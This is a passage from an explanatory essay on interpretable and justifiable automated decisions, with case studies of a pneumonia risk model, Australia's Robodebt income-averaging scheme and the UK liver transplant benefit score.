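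This seems right about the cause of the error, but it doesn't show that readability was unnecessary. The researchers knew that they wanted to decide whom to admit, yet they noticed the mismatch only after reading a rule. From understanding the data, they would have known that treatment might distort the predictions, but reading the model let them identify one group of patients for whom it did. A good procedure would use both, then test the corrected model in a trial that reports results separately for the groups doctors worry about.

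Most of the information the FDA recommends giving clinicians would not have exposed the problem either. A developer could truthfully have described the 14,199 patients, the intended use and the excellent test results. The most useful item would have been the key variables behind a recommendation, which were missing from the mammogram tool. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would have had a reason to ask why. Labeling the prediction as the risk of death under usual treatment would also have helped.

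Regulating medical AI as a device doesn't guarantee the kind of trial that the drug comparison calls for. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some devices may not need such a trial, for example if they only measure something on a scan. Still, such trials seem to be rare, which is a problem for anyone who would accept an unexplained model because trials have proved that it works.

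The FDA is considering how to evaluate generative AI, which produces text and other content and whose workings are especially hard to follow. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that doesn't change any policy. In it, the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if developers monitored their products closely afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In September, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

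Monitoring after approval would reveal the asthma error only after hospitals started sending asthma patients home, and only if someone counted their deaths separately. If doctors ignored the model and kept admitting these patients, the records would continue to match its predictions.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

The 2024 review warns that clinicians may place too much confidence in models that emphasise explainability, and that they seem to become worse at finding and correcting major errors. Seeing the reasons for a prediction ought to help doctors notice when it is wrong, but an explanation might have the opposite effect if it makes the prediction look as though someone has already checked it.

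*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more optimistic. It argues that these explanations can give clinicians a better working understanding of a black box and make their joint decisions with it more accurate, even if, as critics object, they only approximate what it does.

Explanations could in fact improve decisions overall and still make doctors worse at catching errors. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. With invented figures, an experiment might find:

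| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77 |
| Prediction with explanation | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 |

With the explanation, doctors make six more correct decisions, but they follow wrong advice eight times instead of five. The explanation would look helpful in a study that measured only overall accuracy and harmful in one that used only wrong predictions, so an experiment has to report results for correct and wrong predictions separately. A hospital would also want to know which ten patients received wrong predictions, because errors that fall mainly on people with asthma are more worrying than errors scattered at random.

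When a doctor sees a strange reason in a post hoc explanation of a neural network, it might come from the network or from the explanation method. The doctor may dismiss a real fault as an artefact of the explanation method, or waste time on a fault that the network doesn't have. An additive model avoids this problem because its explanation consists of the numbers it added to make the prediction.

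Caruana and colleagues show how this can work even when a model is too large for anyone to read in full. They built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% probability of returning. The patient's earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year, contributed most to that prediction, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A doctor could use that list to judge whether this discharge was different from the earlier ones. The example shows what doctors can learn from such a model, but it does not show that they would make better decisions with it.

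Another argument for post hoc explanations is that they help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. That can be true even if the explanation isn't faithful. If it draws attention to a patient's high fever and low blood pressure, those facts may be good medical grounds for admission, whatever the network relied on. The doctor still has to judge whether they are good grounds. In the asthma case, even a faithful explanation would have given the doctor a bad reason to send the patient home.

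A doctor also can't reject a bad reason that the explanation leaves out. Caruana and colleagues listed only the six terms that raised each patient's predicted risk the most. A similar list for the pneumonia model would leave out asthma, because asthma lowered the predicted risk.

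## Robodebt in Australia: a simple rule without a lawful basis

Robodebt was the scheme that the Australian government used to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government divided people's annual pay by the number of fortnights in a year, then demanded money from those who had apparently earned more while on benefits than they had reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the method was neither accurate nor lawful as the government used it. Complexity can't have been the reason, because the method rested on a single division, whereas doctors had to study the pneumonia model's 56 graphs to notice that something was wrong. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said that the scheme "was not technically an AI system".

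### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, while the tax office holds figures for much longer periods. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how Robodebt combined the two. The software divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for a given fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed, it recalculated the benefit as though they had earned the average, and demanded the difference:

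$$\text{alleged debt} = \sum_{\text{fortnights on benefit}} \bigl[B(\text{reported income}) - B(\text{annual pay}/26)\bigr]$$

Here $B$ is the benefit due at a given fortnightly income, and the sum covers the fortnights in which the average exceeds the reported income.

Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. The job ends, and from January to June the worker lives on benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 total evenly across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and so wrongly attributes A$13,000 of income to the months on benefits.

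This becomes a debt under the following invented benefit rules. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. Someone who earns A$1,000 in a fortnight is entitled to only A$50, so the worker appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. The table compares this worker with two others who also earned A$26,000 in the year, claimed benefits from January to June and reported no income.

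| When the person worked | Real income per fortnight on benefit | Averaged income | Real overpayment | Alleged debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December only | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| All year, at steady pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| January to June only | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

The rule is badly wrong about the first person, right about the second and too lenient with the third. All three have the same annual figure, so no method that uses only that figure, including a neural network, can tell them apart.

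The example assumes a tax record that covers the whole year. If the record had shown that the job ended in December, and the software had spread the pay only over the months worked, this worker would not have been given a false debt. Casual workers would still have been at risk, because their pay varies within a job. According to a report written for the Royal Commission and summarised by its author at Austaxpolicy, averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

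### The burden of proof and the letters

The department had used averaging before, but rarely and usually by agreement, according to the Australian law journal LSJ. It usually asked recipients and employers what someone had earned in the fortnights concerned, which took a lot of staff time. In late 2014, about 260,000 people had records that didn't match for the latest year, and the department had enough staff to check about 30,000. Robodebt's designers proposed 866,857 checks and expected gross savings of A$1.2 billion. They planned to do this by treating the tax data as correct unless the recipient supplied better information.

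Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes the letters recipients received. The first told them that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink. They had to confirm or update their income by a set date, or the government would rely on the tax information, which might result in a debt. Murphy does not mention any statement that the department would spread the pay evenly. If the recipient didn't explain the difference, a second letter stated the debt and the rights of review.

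People could have understood the rule, but the letters, as Murphy describes them, gave them little chance to. A faithful explanation would have been easy to write: "Your employer reported A$26,000 for the year. We have assumed that you earned A$1,000 of it in every fortnight, including those after January." The worker in the example would have seen the mistake at once, but the department would still have had no evidence that the worker earned anything after January.

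Staff who worked on the proposal accepted that some debts would be inaccurate, but thought that internal review and appeals dealt with the risk. They relied on contestability to make up for a missing justification. That might work if objecting were easy, but people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Murphy also thought the government should have had a proper legal basis before it claimed that citizens owed it money.

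### Advice from 2014

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy. In October 2014 an official at Human Services concluded from the legislation that averaging was allowed, although the policy was to assess pay when people earned or received it. Two Social Services officials heard about the plan that month. They later recalled finding it laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they didn't say so to Human Services.

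On 31 October Social Services began seeking internal advice. A week later an official in its policy branch replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that the resulting debts could be wrong, and that it was hard to see how anyone could defend them in a tribunal or court. In December a departmental lawyer wrote more cautiously that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Both could reach these views by comparing a description of the method with the Act, without testing the software.

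Human Services tested averaging on data from 2010–11, and it produced a debt in 94% of cases. That figure measures how often the rule generates a debt, not how often the debt was owed, since the rule also generates one for the blameless worker in the example. According to another summary, averaging made debts about 13% larger, so officials had reason to ask which amount the law required. In January 2015 the department put three questions to its own lawyers, and their reply did not address whether averaging was lawful.

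In February a briefing to ministers said that the scheme would need a change in the law. The March Cabinet paper did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way officials assessed income would not change. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this last statement was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

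### Tribunal decisions, a concession and two settlements

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. Murphy points out that the government could have followed these decisions or appealed to a court to settle the question, but it did neither and the scheme continued.

Deanna Amato then brought a test case. Centrelink had claimed A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply and seized her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring the debt invalid. The information available to the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the money, and the conclusion that she did was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information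 Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. Because the government conceded, it never had to fully defend averaging at trial.

A class action covered the other recipients. In 2021 Murphy declared averaged debts invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied solely on tax data, with no evidence that the person earned a constant amount. Under that declaration, an averaged figure might still be defensible if other evidence showed that the person's pay was steady. The same formula can therefore be justified for one person but not another, depending on what else the department knows about them.

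Some recipients had received too much. Many sent in payslips, and the department used these to calculate a valid debt. Murphy thought such people had weak claims, and they received nothing from the settlement. An averaged debt could also be correct, like the second one in the table, but the department could not know this without checking.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the unpaid debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million. At that time Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy.

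The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the parties signed a new one for up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved it in June 2026. It covers a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The claim never went to trial, but Beach considered it stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

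### Would publishing the formula have stopped the scheme?

Robodebt was largely a black box to recipients in the first year or so, and the government's secrecy was much of what went wrong for them. Had the government published the formula, the worker in the example could have replied that the job ended in December, without having to guess what the department had done. But the worker still would not have known that the law requires evidence about each fortnight, and would still have had to find the payslips. Publishing the formula would have helped Amato even less, because she didn't know she had a debt to dispute.

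Lawyers who knew the Act supplied what recipients lacked. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, notes that legal experts had set out what was wrong with the law and the maths three years before the government gave in. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, partly because of averaging, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. Publishing the formula in July 2015 might have brought the criticism forward and spared some people a demand, but there is little reason to think it would have ended the scheme.

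The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, was in a much better position than the public. The Ombudsman knew about averaging in early 2017 and asked Social Services for any legal advice on it. The department sent the 2014 advice with new, more favourable advice, and said the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. According to the Royal Commission, this was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the investigation. It cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and recommended no prosecutions.

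Secrecy helped the scheme survive, but secrecy about the legal advice mattered more than secrecy about the formula. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the blame on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. Without a warning from officials, ministers could keep claiming that the scheme was lawful. Cabinet is the strongest example for the objection, because a minister who read about averaging in the March 2015 paper might have asked whether the law allowed it. Even there, knowing the formula would have helped mainly by prompting a request for the legal advice.

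Interpretability made the fault easy to find. An official who knew the law identified it within a week, eight months before the scheme began, whereas a complex model might have needed the testing described in earlier sections. Interpretability also allowed the court to define the invalid debts precisely. But it could not supply the requirement to look at each fortnight, which came from the Act, or the facts about each fortnight, which had to come from payslips or employers. Someone with the power to stop the scheme also had to act on the fault, and that happened only after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

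### Changes since 2019

The government no longer raises debts based solely on averaged income. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, some of them about automated decisions in general. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. It also recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language on their websites, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

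The Royal Commission also recommended that a budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to ministers with the proposal. It wanted officials to have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance decisions that raise important points of social security law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

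For Robodebt, the rule about legal advice would probably have made more difference than publishing the algorithm. Ministers would have received the December 2014 opinion along with the proposal. That opinion was a single cautious sentence, and they might have approved the scheme anyway. But the proposal would also have had to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. Lawyers outside the two departments might then have considered whether income averaging was lawful, more than four years before the Solicitor-General did.

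## Liver allocation in Britain: defending a ranking with reasons

Critics of how Britain allocates donated livers have a harder case to make than critics of Robodebt, who could point to a statute that the scheme broke. Someone has to rank the patients, the designers of the ranking wanted to save lives, and the formula is public. The critics dispute whether it ranks patients on good grounds.

At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the liver list of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the allocation system. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, 69 people died in one year before they could get a liver.

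### How the score ranks patients

Before 2018, according to a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and chose a recipient by blood group, size and greatest need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a score that combines a few blood tests. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, describes a simulation that compared this arrangement with ranking patients by need, utility or benefit. Ranking by need favours whoever is likely to die soonest without a transplant, and ranking by utility favours whoever will live longest after one. Benefit is the difference between how long a patient would live with a transplant and without one. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave patients as a whole the most years of life.

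NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) introduced a national ranking by benefit on 20 March 2018. According to its *Ninety Month Review*, the ranking applies to livers donated after brain death. Transplant centres still choose the recipient when a liver is donated after the donor's heart has stopped.

For each liver, a computer calculates a *Transplant Benefit Score* for the patients on the national list, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that the score is the difference between two predictions: how long the patient would live with this liver, and how long without a transplant. Both predictions stop at five years:

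$$\text{score} = \int_0^{5} \bigl[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $S_{\text{with}}(t)$ is the chance that the patient is alive $t$ years from now with the liver, and $S_{\text{without}}(t)$ is the same chance without a transplant. The result, converted into days, is the extra life the patient can expect within the next five years. A patient expected to live 4.5 of those years with the liver and 1 year without it gains 3.5 years, or about 1,280 days.

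### The effect of counting only five years

Years of life beyond the fifth add nothing to the score. Suppose a younger patient would live for 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient for 1 year without and 12 with. Their gains depend on how many years the formula counts:

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
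| 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 | 11 |
| No limit | 26 | 11 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much life but comes second under the five-year limit. Doubling the limit wouldn't change the order.

A patient group warned about this in 2015, before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues report that the designers set the limit because they had five years of follow-up data but none for longer periods.

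Researchers in Edinburgh later estimated how large the effect was. They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit, filled in the other inputs with representative values, and calculated scores. Younger and older patients were equally ill by UKELD, with a median of 56 in both groups, but their scores were very different:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
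|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Survival with a transplant barely differs between the groups. About 85% of patients live at least five years after the operation, so almost everyone can expect to live about 4.5 of those five years. The score therefore mostly measures need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although NHSBT had chosen to rank patients by benefit.

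Some older patients in the study scored high enough for a likely offer even though they weren't ill enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities jointly cite the study and ask NHSBT to reconsider how the formula weighs age. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties.

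The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients has also widened. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the difference has since grown to 156 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were, but the Edinburgh results suggest that very ill younger patients could.

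Younger patients also may not gain the most, although the invented example suggests that they do. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who received transplants with people who didn't, over a period much longer than five years. The gain was 6.43 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, 4.93 for those aged 18 to 29 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or more. These figures exclude survival beyond a time limit, so the youngest group's gain is probably larger than 4.93 years. On this evidence, measuring survival over a longer period would remove most of the advantage that the score gives to patients in their sixties, but it might not put the youngest patients first.

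### The defence of the scheme and the 2025 review

The developers' evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients also survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers add that death rates on the list became equal across age groups.

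A defender could also argue that the younger patient in the example has four years to get another liver and the older one has only a year, so both are more likely to live if the older patient gets this one. This is a good argument for ranking by urgency, but NHSBT gives the public a different one. On its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, it says the scheme will help place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit, and that it expects the scheme to increase the years of life gained. The argument from urgency also leaves out the harm of waiting. One patient quoted by the charities waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second.

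An official committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. Its draft recommendations, as PSC Support's *NLOS* describes them, include a need-based score that accounts for quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They would also end the use of age as an unadjusted input, give patients a way to appeal, and provide a tool for calculating scores. If NHSBT adopts them, it will rank patients openly by need.

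In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase, implementation. Rowe had co-written a letter to *The Lancet* criticising the scheme, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) still offers livers through the national scheme under its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force since 3 October 2025. Implementation may be slow, since PSC Support complains that NHSBT had failed for more than five years to make some previously agreed adjustments.

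### Reasons that move a decision and reasons that support it

A patient who asks why the formula counts only five years can get two kinds of answer. One is a *motivating reason*, one that moved somebody to act. Here, the designers used five years because they had the data. The other is a *normative reason*, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it moved anyone. The argument that younger patients can wait longer is a normative reason for favouring older ones, and its merit doesn't depend on whether the designers thought of it.

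Babic and colleagues build their theory of justifiability on this distinction. In one of their examples, John donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, knowing that the blood service will test for it. His wish to find out explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he might infect someone else and his own doctor could do the same test.

They argue that a good explanation of a decision has to give motivating reasons, which post hoc methods are meant to supply but can't for a black box. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without examining the model's inner workings. They conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is reliable and justifiable, much as they trust medicines whose mechanism is unknown.

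Courts already work in roughly this way, according to Babic and colleagues. An American appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and checks the trial judge's written reasons for legal errors. It doesn't investigate whether something else influenced the judge, such as a former prosecutor's tendency to believe the police. It limits itself to the stated reasons partly because several legal arguments can lead to the same result, and partly because judges may not know what really influenced them.

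The theory would apply to a patient like Tom, whom a black-box model has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of weights from LIME would not reliably show which factors determined his ranking, and it would not show whether the ranking was fair. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful operation and his expected years of life with those of other patients. It might also rest on absolute limits, such as a rule that race and religion must never count.

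Babic and colleagues think people have a strong claim to a justification when an automated system distributes something scarce, such as medical care, but that it would make no sense to justify each trade by a financial algorithm. For cases in between, an institution could provide justifications on request. Having to give reasons exposes those in power to criticism and treats the person who loses out with respect. Babic and colleagues also recognise that justifications can be misused to placate people so that they stop complaining.

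The liver score is an unusual test of this theory because it uses regression models that specialists can read. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, also built a web calculator for it. The calculator helped Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discover how the score treated people her age after health officials had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. The theory's claim about unexplainable models therefore doesn't apply here, but its other claim does, because Meredith still had no reason to accept her score even though she could calculate it.

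### What the institution would have to write

Górski applies a similar idea to credit and is more specific about what applicants should receive. He argues that the right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive should include a legal justification. The lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then connect them to the decision in a logical argument. It could not simply point to a score from an outside agency. Górski compares the lender to a judge, who has to give reasons for accepting an expert witness's opinion.

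He also draws on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. They say a company should tell people which categories of data it uses and why it considers them relevant. It should also explain how it builds a person's profile, why the profile is relevant, and how it uses the profile to make decisions. The phone lender would therefore have to explain why the age of a phone is relevant, which would be hard to do without evidence.

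Górski's reading of the directive goes beyond its wording, which requires an explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effects. He argues that the reference to effects shows that lawmakers wanted more than a technical account. He is right, but an account of effects could still be purely descriptive. His argument from purpose is better. Borrowers have a right to state their point of view, and they need arguments to answer to use that right well.

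The most practical proposal comes from Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*. They want justifications to have four properties:

- *Normative*: it states the values and aims behind the system, not just its mechanics.
- *Argumentative*: it includes points of view for and against.
- *Challengeable*: it invites disagreement and doesn't present itself as the final word.
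- *Relational*: it suits the relationship between the institution and the person who receives it.

They illustrate the idea with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sample text gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles the agency said had guided the design. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice, without which the list would show only what the agency had promised.

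They also distinguish *local justifications*, which defend one person's result, from *global justifications*, which defend the system as a whole. A patient might accept that NHSBT applied the liver formula correctly to her and still reject the formula. She would then need somewhere to challenge the policy, because checking her record would change nothing.

A justification of the liver score might read: "We rank you below patients who we expect to die sooner without a transplant. We count only the next five years, because we lacked data on longer periods when we designed the score. This understates what some younger patients would gain, which we accept because older patients have less time to wait. Patient groups disagree, and you can appeal." NHSBT would have to introduce an appeals process before it could truthfully say that patients can appeal.

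Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision, but their paper doesn't test this. The closest evidence they cite is a project in which people affected by a food donation system helped choose its priorities and became more willing to accept decisions that sent donations elsewhere. Patients who only receive a letter about a rule may react differently, because they had no say in it.

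### Good reasons for a decision made on bad grounds

Suppose an official moves a friend to the top of the liver transplant list and then learns that the friend was also the sickest patient. The official can now give an excellent and entirely true justification for the ranking.

Babic and colleagues accept that people can invent justifications. They reply that a stated reason at least gives others something to examine, and that being misleading makes a justification worse. They also concede in a footnote that an appeals court would want to know whether the trial judge had taken a bribe. This concession weakens their theory more than they allow, because it means that what caused a decision matters at least sometimes, and that somebody has to be able to investigate it.

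Unlike a model, a judge also writes an opinion and can be held to its reasoning in later cases. A model like Tom's produces only a ranking, so the hospital has to supply the reasons, possibly without knowing whether the ranking follows them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts a 2022 talk in which Babic made a similar complaint about post hoc explanations. He imagined a court clerk who says that a judge refused parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk has found a reason that fits the result, and a hospital that defends a ranking it has never examined may be doing the same, even if its reasons sound more respectable.

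Kolářová and Schmude warn that without explanations to ground them, justifications can satisfy readers while concealing discrimination, and they want institutions to provide both. They add that people more easily accept arguments that confirm what they already believe.

An auditor can check a stated reason by applying it to other cases. If the official claims to put the sickest patient first, the auditor can look at whether the same official did so last month. The phone lender's stated reason, low income, failed this check because the lender accepted the same income from people with newer phones. NHSBT's stated reason, the greatest gain in life, also does badly, because the formula ignores every year after the fifth. "Greatest need" fits the Edinburgh figures fairly well. An auditor can check a black box in the same way if they can see enough of its decisions.

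### When the law asks for the cause

Discrimination law often depends on what actually caused a decision. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant partly out of racial prejudice, and the applicant had less experience than the person who got the job. The difference in experience is a good normative reason, but it doesn't clear the employer. Under the main US employment discrimination statute, an employer breaks the law if race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. US rules on credit refusals likewise require lenders to give their actual reasons.

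Babic and colleagues can answer part of this objection. Their theory allows an absolute ban on using race, and it lets a justification rest on the process as well as the outcome. But enforcing the ban requires causal evidence about whether race had any influence. An examiner can get that evidence without a complete explanation of how the model works, by testing for the influence of race and its stand-ins.

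Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an organisation defend direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but provides no such general defence for direct race discrimination. Showing that the liver score gives younger patients lower priority because of their age would therefore not be enough to prove unlawful discrimination. NHSBT could respond with evidence that older patients die sooner without a transplant, and a court would have to weigh that evidence against the harm to younger patients.

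### Disagreement about the right standard

People who agree on every fact about the liver score can still disagree about who should get a liver first. Some want to save whoever is closest to death, while others want to gain as many years of life as possible. The patient group that objected in 2015 argued that younger people have not yet had the chance to live their lives. Trivedi reported that patients also considered responsibility, since younger people were often born with their disease, while older people more often developed theirs through choices such as drinking.

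Babic and colleagues don't choose between such standards, though they lean towards weighing benefits and harms, with room for absolute limits. They let each field decide whether to judge the process, the outcomes or both. For reaching a decision, they recommend *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. They reject opinion polls because a majority can support something deeply wrong, as majorities once supported slavery. Reflective equilibrium is reasonable advice for a committee, but two careful committees could use it and end up with different rankings.

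Even their example of a ranking that is hard to justify is disputable. It puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health at the top of an organ queue, followed by 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. The racial pattern is alarming, but someone who thinks the sickest should come first could defend the order, much as defenders of the British scheme explain why older patients receive more livers.

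Narayanan and colleagues worry that automation settles such questions by default. The formula ends up maximising total years of life because these are easy to add up and no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. They don't oppose that aim, but they want a democratic process to choose it.

Adding more considerations doesn't necessarily help. Poor quality of life, for example, can raise or lower a patient's priority. The patient charities want a miserable life on the waiting list to raise it. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that systems which count *quality-adjusted* years can lower the priority of disabled people, because each year gained counts for less if the disability remains after treatment.

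Public pressure can change a standard quickly. On 2 December 2026 NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, after doctors and families had objected that children waited five times longer than adults (The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026)). Under the old rule, children came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. The pressure explains the timing of the change, but whether the new rule is better depends on other factors, such as how long children and adults can survive while they wait.

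People who disagree about whether to prioritise need or benefit can still agree that a formula which stops at five years is a poor measure of lifetime benefit. Some faults are faults by any standard, and one of them affected people with liver cancer.

### The evidence behind a justification

The first version of the score used separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, because the data came from different sources. Changing only a patient's diagnosis from no cancer to cancer made the score predict that the patient would live longer without a transplant. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, and NHSBT revised it in 2022. Specialists could read both models, but researchers found the problem only when they ran the models on simulated patients.

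According to a reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the ranking in *The Lancet*, replying that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might be a good reason to rank some of them lower. But it doesn't make it plausible that cancer lengthens anyone's life, so it can't justify that part of the calculation.

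No argument about fairness would have revealed this error. Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable. To establish that a model is reliable, an institution has to test its predictions separately for different groups of patients, including groups that its data describe badly. The gap in survival between older and younger patients needs the same scrutiny, because the Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted it. This could have happened in a way that resembles the asthma problem. If the old system gave livers to the sickest younger patients quickly, the records would contain little about how soon those patients would have died without a transplant.

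It also matters whether the computer runs the rule that the institution defends. In September 2019 NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, and at the same time what its *Ninety Month Review* calls "an unexpected and untested change" entered the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared by name when the system matched a liver, and a justification of the published formula could not have covered it.

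Showing that the scheme saves lives requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Deaths on the waiting list fell after NHSBT introduced the score, but it switched from regional to national offers at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this switch may explain some of the improvement, because livers could now reach very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. The developers' evaluation also covers only two years, so it can show that fewer people died while waiting, but not whether the scheme gained more years of life over the following decades, when younger recipients would benefit most.

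Finally, an institution should record its reasons when it makes a choice. The designers of the liver score did this for the five-year limit, which lets critics ask whether the reason still holds. In 2025 the patient charities pointed out that more data had become available, so anyone who wants to keep the limit now needs a different reason for it.

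## Language models that give reasons for their own decisions

The black-box model that ranked Tom for a kidney produced only a place in the queue, so the hospital had to find the reasons. A *language model*, a system trained to continue a text, can produce both a decision and reasons for it. Given a loan application, it can write "refuse", and if the lender asks why, it writes a fluent paragraph about debt and income. LIME and SHAP return numbers that somebody still has to put into words, so a lender would understandably prefer the paragraph.

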